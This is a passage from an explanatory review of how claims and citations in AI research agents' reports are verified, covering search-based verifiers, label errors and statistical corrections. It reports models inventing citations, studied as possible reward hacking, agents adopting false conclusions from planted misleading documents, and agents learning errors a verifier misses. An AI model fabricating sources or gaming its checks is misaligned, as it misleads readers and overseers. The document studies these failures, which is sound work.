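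These experiments changed the reward and observed the result. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, instead looked for signs of reward hacking in models that developers had already released. The study tested three families of open models at four training stages each, for a total of 12 versions. Each version answered 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine under four prompts. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi registered the predictions before collecting any answers.

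Contrary to Naboulsi's main prediction about training, invented citations did not increase significantly more steeply on questions about obscure works than on questions about well-known ones. With three more models in the analysis, the estimated increase was slightly steeper for well-known works.

Invented citations became much more common with training. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the increase appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage uses no reward, which is evidence against rewards alone causing the problem. The base models rarely cited anything, so they had fewer opportunities to invent a source.

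Another prediction, about the prompt's wording, held up. Asking for citations raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in the trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 with the three added models included. One of those three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a trained model. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect.

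Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking, because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model with a reward that favored citations, and the number per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Software extracted 12 case names from one set of answers, and all had the right form, but someone would have to look up each name to know whether the case exists. One of them, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

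Such lookups can be unreliable too. Naboulsi's software searched five databases of papers and court rulings, and its verdicts matched blind human labels on only 46% of 50 citations. It often couldn't tell whether a cited source didn't exist or was just missing from the databases. If it had been used as a training reward, it would have penalized agents for citing many real sources.

Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%, but 88% of the citations in that sample were real, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations, weighted to represent the whole collection, the combined system was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for accepting everything. The search model hadn't reviewed the citations that the databases confirmed as real, and the databases' verdicts matched the human labels for only 12 of the 20 sampled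 from that group. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels, so the figures depend on one person's judgment.

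## Does it help to let the verifier search for evidence itself?

Searching lets a verifier catch false claims that match their cited sources, if better evidence is online and the verifier finds it. On sentences from expert-level research reports, a verifier built for the task is 83% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87% accurate with GPT-5. Older search-based methods do worse on the same sentences than a verifier that passes every one.

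Searching lets a verifier check a claim against all the available evidence, not just the cited page. Wu and colleagues have their verifier judge both whether the citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true. When judging the citation, it may use only the pages that the report cites for the claim. When judging whether the claim is true, it may use everything it has found, but not its memory. The table applies these rules to the footbridge and to the takeover price from *Deep FinResearch Bench*.

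| Claim | What the verifier finds | Citation | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footbridge opened in 1911 | The cited history page and a council notice of the 1913 opening | Supported | Contradicted |
| The footbridge opened in 1911 | Only the cited history page | Supported | Supported |
| Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion | No cited page, but several news reports | Insufficient material | Supported |

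In the second row, the verdict on the fact adds nothing, because it comes from the same page as the verdict on the citation.

### Small claims and search snippets

Early methods split a text into small claims and look up each one. FActScore (2023) compares the claims with Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) searches Google instead and judges each claim from snippets, the few lines of text a search engine shows for each result. VeriScore (2024) works similarly but skips statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions.

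SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own and checks that it is relevant. It then writes and runs five search queries and gives a verdict. *EAVer* (2026) counts eight model calls and five searches per claim, or 2,400 calls and 1,500 searches for a report with 300 claims.

*OpenFactCheck* (2024) compared several of these systems on human-labeled claims. Web searches produced more useful evidence than Wikipedia, which covers fewer subjects. The systems still struggled to detect false claims.

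A strong model may not need to search for well-known facts. On one set of claims from long texts, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a macro F1 of 72.2% without searching, compared with 74.1% for a small model that *EAVer* trained to search. This may not hold for events after a model's training, or for obscure facts like the footbridge's opening year.

### Claims without a citation

Many sentences in a report have no citation of their own. *DEER* tries to recover their sources from earlier in the report. A model identifies the earlier sentences that a sentence depends on, and the sentence inherits their citations. If C(s) is the set of sources that sentence s cites, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the verifier checks s against

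V(s) = C(s) ∪ (the sources in C(k) for every sentence k in R(s)).

In the paper's example, a report cites a source for the claim that certain solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductors, and the next paragraph infers that solar farms will need less land. Neither has a citation, so the verifier checks both against the source for the 45% figure. If the model links a sentence to the wrong source, the verifier will usually reject the sentence, so the mistake is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false pass.

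The same example ends with a claim that the new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier in the report supplies a source for it, so *DEER* leaves it unverified, although a buyer of solar panels would want that claim checked more than the others. *DEER* extends the sourcing check to more sentences, but it fetches only pages that the report cites, so it doesn't test the sentences against outside evidence, even though one of its measures is called "Claim Factuality". A full evaluation of a report costs about $0.50 to $1.

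Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, built a verifier that searches the web whether or not a claim has a citation. GPT-5-mini divides the report into parts and picks out the main statements that involve numbers, dates, events, places or people. It then searches Google and opens pages for up to 30 turns before it gives one of three verdicts:

- **Right:** Reliable public information matches the statement.
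- **Wrong:** Reliable sources contradict the statement or part of it.
- **Unknown:** There is too little evidence to decide on all or part of it.

The researchers collected 100 reports from each of nine agents, mostly in August and September 2025. The table gives the results for six of the agents.

| Agent | Statements checked per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
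| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

The headline score is the share of statements marked Right, which is easy to mistake for the share that are true. For all nine agents, Unknown was more common than Wrong. Even if every verdict is correct, the share of true statements in Claude's reports could be anywhere from 61% to 89%, depending on how many of the Unknown ones are true. For Manus, the range is 82% to 96%.

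Four experts also labeled 80 statements, and the verifier agreed with them on 73%, with Wrong and Unknown counted as one verdict. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 disputed statements and sided with the verifier on 14. In one of those 14, a report gave the computing time for training DeepSeek-V3 as 2,788 million hours instead of 2.788 million, and the first expert had missed the error. The 73% agreement therefore probably understates the verifier's accuracy. But GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as the verifier's model and may make the same errors, and the researchers didn't re-examine the statements on which the experts and the verifier had agreed.

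One of the verifier's counted errors is debatable. A report put the price of a basic AI system for sorting patients by urgency at $50,000 to $200,000. The verifier found a web page with exactly that range, but other pages gave different ranges for AI in healthcare, some above $1 million, and it answered Unknown. The researchers count this as an error because a source gives the figure. By that standard, one matching page is enough, so the test is no stricter than a support check. Unknown seems the better answer for a reader who wants to know what such systems cost.

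### How DeepFact-Eval works

Claims in reports for specialists are harder to check, because the evidence may be a condition or a number deep inside a paper. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built for such reports, works as follows:

1. It reads the whole report to find the context of the claim, such as which study "that study" refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries that cover different parts of the relevant literature.
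3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarizes each one.
4. It asks detailed questions about each document, to recover facts that matter to the claim and that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it returns to step 2 for a second and final round. Otherwise, it gives a verdict and an explanation that refers to the documents.

A sentence counts as supported only if sources cover every fact in it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. All other sentences count as unsupported, including those with inconclusive evidence.

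Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as control theory and public health. About a fifth of the sentences contained planted errors. Specialists supplied the gold labels and revised them over several rounds, partly in response to DeepFact-Eval's objections. This may favor DeepFact-Eval in the comparison. The counts below are approximate and derived from the published rates. All the verifiers ran on GPT-4.1 except the one in the last row.

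| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences rejected, of 381 | Unsupported sentences passed, of 240 | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 240 | 55 | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 226 | 48 | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 4 | 188 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 42 | 105 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 45 | 56 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 31 | 48 | Not given |

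A verifier that passed every sentence would be right about 61% of the time, more often than SAFE, VeriScore or the two other snippet-based methods in the test. SAFE passed no more unsupported sentences than DeepFact-Eval did with GPT-5. It was less accurate because it rejected 226 supported sentences, while DeepFact-Eval rejected 31. A person checking every rejection would therefore waste far more time with SAFE.

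Snippet methods reject so many good sentences because the evidence for an expert-level claim is rarely in one quotable line. It may be spread over a whole paper, and when the snippets don't contain it, these methods tend to label the claim "unsupported". The scoring makes this worse because SAFE and VeriScore judge small claims, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed. If a method passed 85% of true claims and its errors were independent, a true sentence with four claims would pass only 52% of the time.

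GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team turned into a verifier, made the opposite error, passing 78% of the unsupported sentences because it accepted pages on the same topic as evidence for the specific claim. A larger search budget raised the cost to $0.28 per sentence without improving accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute DeepFact-Eval's better results to its detailed questions, which bring out the technical distinctions that determine whether a source supports a claim.

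Checking 300 sentences one at a time would cost about $350 at December 2025 prices, compared with about $63 for checking them in groups of ten. Grouping lowers accuracy by only seven points, a loss of quality that Huang and colleagues describe as small. But it also nearly doubles the number of unsupported sentences that pass, from 56 to 105, and a reader of a verified report won't see those errors.

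A careful person could also make some of DeepFact-Eval's remaining mistakes. One report stated that some researchers propose training special models to grade long texts. The verifier opened the cited paper, which credits another team with such a model, and accepted the claim. The human labeler also checked the other team's paper and found that the team had used existing models as judges instead of training one. In another case, the verifier confirmed most of a long sentence about a research agent but missed that the sentence put a well-known set of simple questions in the wrong category.

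### Claims less than a day old

News claims are hard to verify for a different reason, since much of the evidence may not exist yet. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested a system called RealTiCheck on such claims. Over six days, they compared its verdicts on 174 claims less than 24 hours old with those of seven professional fact-checkers.

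RealTiCheck searches for news about a claim, judges whether each piece of evidence supports it, and passes the claim if the share of evidence supporting it reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of the claims it passed (a precision of 0.88). A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, F1 rose to 0.87.

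The choice of evidence also mattered. On older test sets, using only mainstream news improved macro F1 by 5.9%, while removing irrelevant pages improved it by 14.7%. Doing both improved it by 19.1%.

These figures measure agreement with professional fact-checkers, who had only the evidence available at the time. If the first reports of an event are wrong, the fact-checkers and the system may make the same mistake, and their agreement will count as a success. Copies of a single agency report could also push a false claim past the threshold if the system counts each copy separately.

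### What support from the literature adds

SciFact is a set of scientific claims with labels and evidence. One claim is that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the study supplied as evidence supports this. When Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on the claim, the verifier rejected it, citing newer research with longer follow-up that had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

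A patient would want to know about the newer research, but it measured a broader set of conditions, including high blood pressure, so both findings could be correct. The search turned up a good reason to qualify the claim, but the verifier rejected the claim instead.

The value of a search depends on how likely it is to expose a false claim. Let r again be the chance that a claim is true if its cited source supports it. Let d be the chance that a search finds contradicting evidence when the claim is false, and f the chance that it appears to find such evidence when the claim is true. If the search finds no contradiction, the probability that the claim is true is

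r(1 − f) ÷ [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − d)].

With the invented values r = 0.95 and f = 0.02, the results are:

| Chance that a search exposes a false claim (d) | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95.1% |
| 60% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 99.5% |

The value of d is probably high for the price of a large takeover, because many journalists and the companies themselves publish the figure. It would also have been high for EVgo's outdated loss figure, since the newer annual report was online. It may be close to zero for the footbridge if the correct year appears only in a paper file at the council. The verifier could give both kinds of claim the same verdict, "supported by the literature", although its search has tested only the claims with a high d.

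### Missing, disputed and inaccessible evidence

Verifiers sometimes wrongly treat a failure to find evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a report stated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometer chips without the most advanced lithography machines and had moved on to mass production at 5 nanometers. The verifier confirmed the first part but found no reliable confirmation of the second in sources from 2023 and 2024. It labeled the statement Wrong, although its instructions call for Unknown when part of a statement can't be verified.

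Paywalls cause the same problem. If the best evidence is in a journal article that the verifier can't open, it may have to rely on the abstract or a news summary, which can leave out the condition that makes a claim false. Wu and colleagues instruct their verifier not to treat failure to obtain a page as a contradiction. That rule prevents some false alarms, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A developer could have the verifier list the pages it failed to open so a person with a subscription can read them.

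Disputed claims need their own verdict, because if a verifier can only pass or reject a claim, the reader can't tell whether the evidence conflicts or is missing. The verifier that Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained in *OpenFC* can answer "conflicting evidence" when credible sources both support and contradict a claim and nothing settles the matter. It has a separate answer for "not enough information". The first answer would suit a claim about climate damage estimates that researchers still dispute, and the second would suit a claim about a bridge that nobody has written about.

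*OpenFC* averaged 70.4% accuracy over six sets of claims. The researchers made the task harder than ordinary use by removing pages published after each claim and blocking fact-checking sites, where the verifier could have copied the answer. The date limit also makes the test more like checking a new claim, for which no later evidence exists.

A search can also miss the truth when the literature is wrong or doesn't address the claim. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval can check claims only against existing publications and can't run experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that covers the whole task of checking a claim, from its citation to the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

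### Finding the same misleading page again

The verifier often searches the same web as the agent, so it may find the page that misled the agent and accept it too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with invented documents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, had a model write documents supporting it, and added these to the material the agents could retrieve. They kept only documents that five models with search tools all identified as misleading when asked about each document separately.

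Without the documents, the agents adopted the false conclusions in none of their reports. With a single document, they did so in an average of 54.7% of reports, across two open-source research agents that each ran on three models. These documents looked like papers from respected institutions. The agents adopted the same conclusions less often when the documents used other styles, and least often when they looked like social media posts.

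The researchers then tested two defenses on one of the agents, DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to corroborate important claims during the research. The second was another agent, running on the same model, that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. This agent could search the web, but it could retrieve the invented documents too.

| Defense | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model |
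|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to corroborate | 37% to 57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The check helped every model, but some much less than others. With Intern-S1-Pro, the share fell from 76% to 58%, and adding the instruction to the check raised it to 62%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent retrieved the invented documents again and believed them. They didn't test a checking agent that used a different model or had no access to those documents, so the results don't show how much either change would help.

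All three models were among the five that had identified every one of these documents as misleading when that was their only task, but they often failed to do so while checking a long report. A developer could therefore have a verifier examine each important source separately before the agent uses it. This would require more searches and would catch only falsehoods that other evidence can expose.

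## Who or what can check the verifier?

People test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, so the measured accuracy depends on the quality of the labels. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that made no mistakes would score 93.3%. More generally, if a verifier is right on a share a of the items, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, the verifier matches this share of the labels:

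a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 6.7% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, a verifier that is right 95% of the time would score about 89% against them, assuming its mistakes are independent of the labelers'. A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the labelers would score higher than its true accuracy.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The 6.7% comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which looked for errors in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking tests. Each example has a label recording whether a document supports a statement. Four models judged every example. Where a verdict differed from the label, three more model checks assessed the explanation for the verdict. Two people then examined the 344 examples whose explanations had passed all three checks.

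| What the people concluded | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The example is ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The label is wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model is wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The two people agreed at first on only 52.4% of the examples. In one ambiguous case, the statement and the document use different names, "Red Devils" and "United", for what is probably Manchester United. A labeler who knows the nickname would call the statement supported, but one who doesn't might not.

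Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second, and its macro F1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4%. Some of this rise is automatic, because Seo and colleagues changed only examples on which at least one of four models had disagreed with the label. They left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models may still have benefited. Any wrong label that all four models agreed with is still in the data.

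Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in older tests. For example, SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported, but the study it supplies as evidence found no convincing link only in the case of the gene's common variants. For one rare variant, the study estimated that the odds of breast cancer were more than twice as high, although the estimate was imprecise.

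Recent models matched ExpertQA's labels only about 60% of the time. Specialists re-examined 30 claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This is good evidence that many of the disputed labels are wrong. However, reviewing only disagreements can raise a verifier's score but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the claims where the verifier and the label agree and may both be wrong.

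### Specialists and hidden test claims

Specialists also misjudge claims in their own fields. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published first-author papers on the relevant topics. Each student wrote six research questions, received agents' reports on them, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The 621 claims used to test DeepFact-Eval came from 15 of these reports, so only about five specialists labeled them.

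The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621. They made 120 of these false by planting errors in real sentences from the reports. They based the errors on mistakes that agents had made in a pilot study, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or drawing a conclusion broader than the evidence. Confirming that a change introduces an error is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. The other 23 were narrow, cited claims that a model and then a person had confirmed. When the specialists later learned how the researchers had made the test claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

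The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right (87 of 143), while someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists had been told about the hidden tests, their full pay depended on passing them, and they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

The 39% error rate doesn't apply to ordinary reports, because most of the test claims were deliberately false. If the score counts only whether a specialist called a claim supported or unsupported, at most 23 of the 56 errors were false alarms. The specialists therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims, or 28% to 47%, which is worrying because they knew the subject. Of the 501 claims that the researchers hadn't altered, 27% were unsupported. A specialist who missed 47% of the unsupported claims but accepted every supported one would judge 87% of the 501 correctly.

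### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists review evidence from agents instead of working alone. They call the procedure audit-then-score:

1. Specialists label the claims, which gives a first version of the gold labels.
2. A verifier judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. A specialist compares the two cases and changes the label only if the verifier's evidence or reasoning is stronger.
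4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels.

The researchers ran three such rounds with increasingly strong verifiers. The specialists didn't know how good each verifier was, but the researchers told them that the agents made errors and that the specialists' own earlier verdicts contained errors too.

| Round | Verifier | Test claims labeled correctly | Claims that needed a specialist's work | Share of specialists' time |
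|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The audits together took about half as long as the first labeling, but the whole project still took more than 400 hours. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its verdicts without an agent's evidence, so some of the improvement may come from rechecking alone.

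Huang and colleagues also tracked how the agent's verdict affected the specialists'. The published percentages imply these counts, which match the first audit.

| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |
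| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |

The agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims (73%), so the specialist and the agent together (80%) did better than either alone. The agent could mislead a correct specialist only when the agent itself was wrong, and there were 23 claims where the specialist was right and the agent was wrong. The agent changed the specialist's mind on four of these (17%), or 2.8% of all claims. A verifier that argued more persuasively for its wrong verdicts might mislead specialists more often.

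The procedure corrected none of the 16 claims that both got wrong. It reviews only disagreements, so it can't find an error they share until a better verifier gives a different verdict.

The researchers also tried agents as auditors. The revised verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's, even when a weaker agent reviewed a stronger one. Using agents costs much less than hiring specialists, but it makes the labels depend on models again. Huang and colleagues plan to use mostly agents for future updates and to bring specialists back once the changes exceed 5% of the labels.

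### Verifiers that disagree

Comparing several verifiers with each other can leave a developer without gold labels unsure which one is accurate. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, five verifiers checked the same agents' answers, and the share of citations they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

Three of the verifiers, AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o, also judged the same 300 cited sentences. AttrScore is a small model trained to check citations, and DeBERTa is a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Going by the published rates, AttrScore flagged 13 citations as unsupported, GPT-4o flagged 20, and DeBERTa flagged 53.

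| Pair of verifiers | Same verdict | Citations that both flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 92% | 5 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 84% | 9 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 83% | 11 |

The high agreement in the middle column comes mostly from citations that both verifiers passed. GPT-4o passed 8 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, so someone using a single verifier to decide which citations to check would get a very different list depending on which one they used.

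By these counts, a majority vote of the three would flag between 15 and 23 citations. None of the verdicts has been compared with a correct answer, so the vote can't show whether that is too many or too few. Replacing AttrScore with another strict verifier would probably raise the number, even though the citations would be the same. The vote wouldn't correct errors that most of the verifiers share.

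The three verifiers are about equally good at ranking citations. In a test with human labels, each gave a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one about 87% to 90% of the time. They differ mainly in how low a score has to be before they flag a citation, and human labels can be used to set that threshold.

### Setting the threshold with human labels

The paper uses a method called split conformal prediction, which works as follows:

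1. People identify a set of unsupported citations, and the verifier gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim.
2. The developer chooses α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. The verifier flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

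With 99 citations labeled unsupported and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation has at least a 90% chance of being flagged if it comes from the same population as the labeled ones. This holds even for a poor verifier, though it will flag more supported citations too.

The condition about the population matters because a threshold set on easy citations can miss harder ones. The researchers first set the threshold using passages from the right paper that didn't answer the question, which were easy to reject. It caught 90% of other citations of this kind, but only 37% of 71 harder ones from SciFact, where the source was about the claim's subject but didn't support it. Resetting the threshold on the harder citations raised their catch rate to 90%, but the verifier then flagged about 46% of all the citations in the agents' answers, which a person would have had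 to review.

The paper recommends labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that the developer plans to check. A random sample of all citations would be safer, because flagged citations exclude the unsupported ones that the verifier passed, which have the highest scores of the unsupported citations. But if 5% of citations are unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten. For a 90% target, the threshold would be the highest of those ten scores, which could mean flagging many good citations.

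This guarantee covers whether claims are supported, not whether they are true. The labels in PubMedQA record whether a medical study's conclusion is yes or no. As the researchers expected, the verifier agreed with these labels about as often as it would by chance (a kappa of 0.02).

### Correcting a pass rate

Human labels can also correct the overall pass rate, which is useful for comparing agents or for reporting how good a batch of reports is. Two error measures are needed:

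- **Sensitivity** is the share of good claims that the verifier passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of faulty claims that it rejects.

The verifier passes most of the good claims and some of the faulty ones, so

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

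Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to verifiers.

Suppose a verifier passes 85% of all claims, and is known to pass 98% of good claims (its sensitivity) and reject 60% of faulty ones (its specificity). The share of claims that are good is then (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.58, or about 78%. Of 1,000 claims, 776 are good and 224 are faulty, and the verifier passes about 760 of the good ones and 90 of the faulty ones, 850 in total. With these error rates, the pass rate overstates the share of good claims unless that share is more than 95%.

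The "true rate" is the share of claims that would pass under the gold labels, so if people labeled only whether each claim was supported, the 78% is a rate of support.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If those estimates came from 100 good and 100 faulty claims, the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' formula would run from about 73% to 84%, even if the verifier had checked an unlimited number of other claims.

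### Error rates that don't carry over

The formula still works if the new reports contain a different share of good claims from the labeled ones. But it assumes that the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These may change if the new reports differ in subject or style, or contain errors that are harder to spot. An agent trained to satisfy a verifier can also learn to make the errors that this verifier misses. The next table shows the corrected rate for specificities other than 0.60, with the same 85% pass rate and 0.98 sensitivity.

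| Specificity on the new reports | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 83% |
| 0.60 | 78% |
| 0.40 | 66% |
| 0.20 | 28% |

DeBERTa shows how large the change can be. On SciFact, it passed only 25% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, it could pass at most 25% of any set of citations, but it passed 82% of the 300 from the agents' answers. The paper attributes much of the high unsupported rate under strict verifiers to the false alarms they made on SciFact. That may be partly right, but the SciFact error rates clearly don't apply to the agents' citations.

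Using the wrong error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two verifiers graded both models, and Fiedler corrected the results using the same error rates for both models.

| Verifier | True lead for Gemma | Lead from raw verdicts | Lead after correction | 95% confidence interval |
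|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 points | −12.7 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 points | −11.5 | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the correction made the error larger. The confidence intervals did not reveal this because they are calculated as if the error rates were the same for both models. Both verifiers were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so when it is close to zero, a small error in the rates causes a large error in the result.

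Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval for Mistral Large, −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model's own answers and uses the verifier's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. It put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead.

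Fiedler recommends publishing a verifier's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and checking whether they differ between the models being compared. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that allows error rates to vary between kinds of output. Both approaches need human-labeled examples from the outputs the developer wants to evaluate.

### How many human labels a verifier can save

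If every new agent needs its own human labels, a verifier may still reduce how many are needed, but the saving can be limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when estimating a model's overall score, a verifier no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a verifier would still need at least 500 with such a verifier, however many verdicts it supplied.

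The proof makes these assumptions:

- Every output is either right or wrong, and so is the verifier's verdict on it.
- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, which means that it would be correct on average over many samples.
- The verifier agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation is right.

A verifier can save at most a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and those labels. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half under these assumptions. High agreement alone isn't enough, since a verifier that passes everything saves no labels, however often its verdicts match the human labels.

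The verifier with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60 is a less extreme case. When 78% of claims are good, it agrees with the labels on 89% of them. It is therefore more accurate than the agent, and the limit doesn't apply. But ρ² is still only 0.46, so the verifier would save at most 46% of the labels.

Experiments gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, leading models of the time saved less than half of the labels except when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, GPT-4 always saved less than half. Lee and colleagues tested seven verifiers on another set of chatbot comparisons, and none did better than using the same number of human labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did better on an easier test.

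A verifier can save more labels when judging is easier than doing the task. According to Dorner and colleagues, a verifier that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. This might apply to a verifier that can look up the right answer in a database, but probably not to one that has to judge a specialist's claim from the same papers the agent read. The limit on these savings applies only to overall scores, so a verifier can still help a reader find particular errors in a report.

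The number of labels needed is manageable for simple claims. Estimating a rate of about 90% to within 3 percentage points takes around 384 labels on randomly chosen claims without a verifier, and at least 192 with one that is subject to the limit. People in Seo and colleagues' study needed about four minutes per example. At that rate, the labeling would take about 26 hours without the verifier and at least 13 with it. But they had the relevant document in front of them and only had to decide whether the model had judged the example correctly. For specialist claims that each take hours to check against the literature, even 192 labels could take months.

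## Which claims can be tested against something other than text?

Some claims can be tested with a calculation, a program or an instrument, without a specialist spending hours in the literature. A verifier can recalculate a growth rate, run code, or compare an agent's account of its work with the log. These tests can give much stronger evidence than a matching quotation, but each works for only some claims and relies on its own assumptions.

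| Claim | Test | What a pass proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 12% | Recalculate from the data | The figure follows from the data | The data are right and the method suits the question |
| The new code fixes the bug | Run the code | The code works in the cases tested | The tests cover everything that matters |
| The agent ran the tests | Compare the account with the log | The agent took that action | The log is complete |
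| The theorem is true | Run a formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement says what its author meant, and the checker works |
| The footbridge can carry an ambulance | Make a new measurement | The bridge carried that load on that day | The test conditions match ordinary use |
| The footbridge opened in 1911 | None of these | | |

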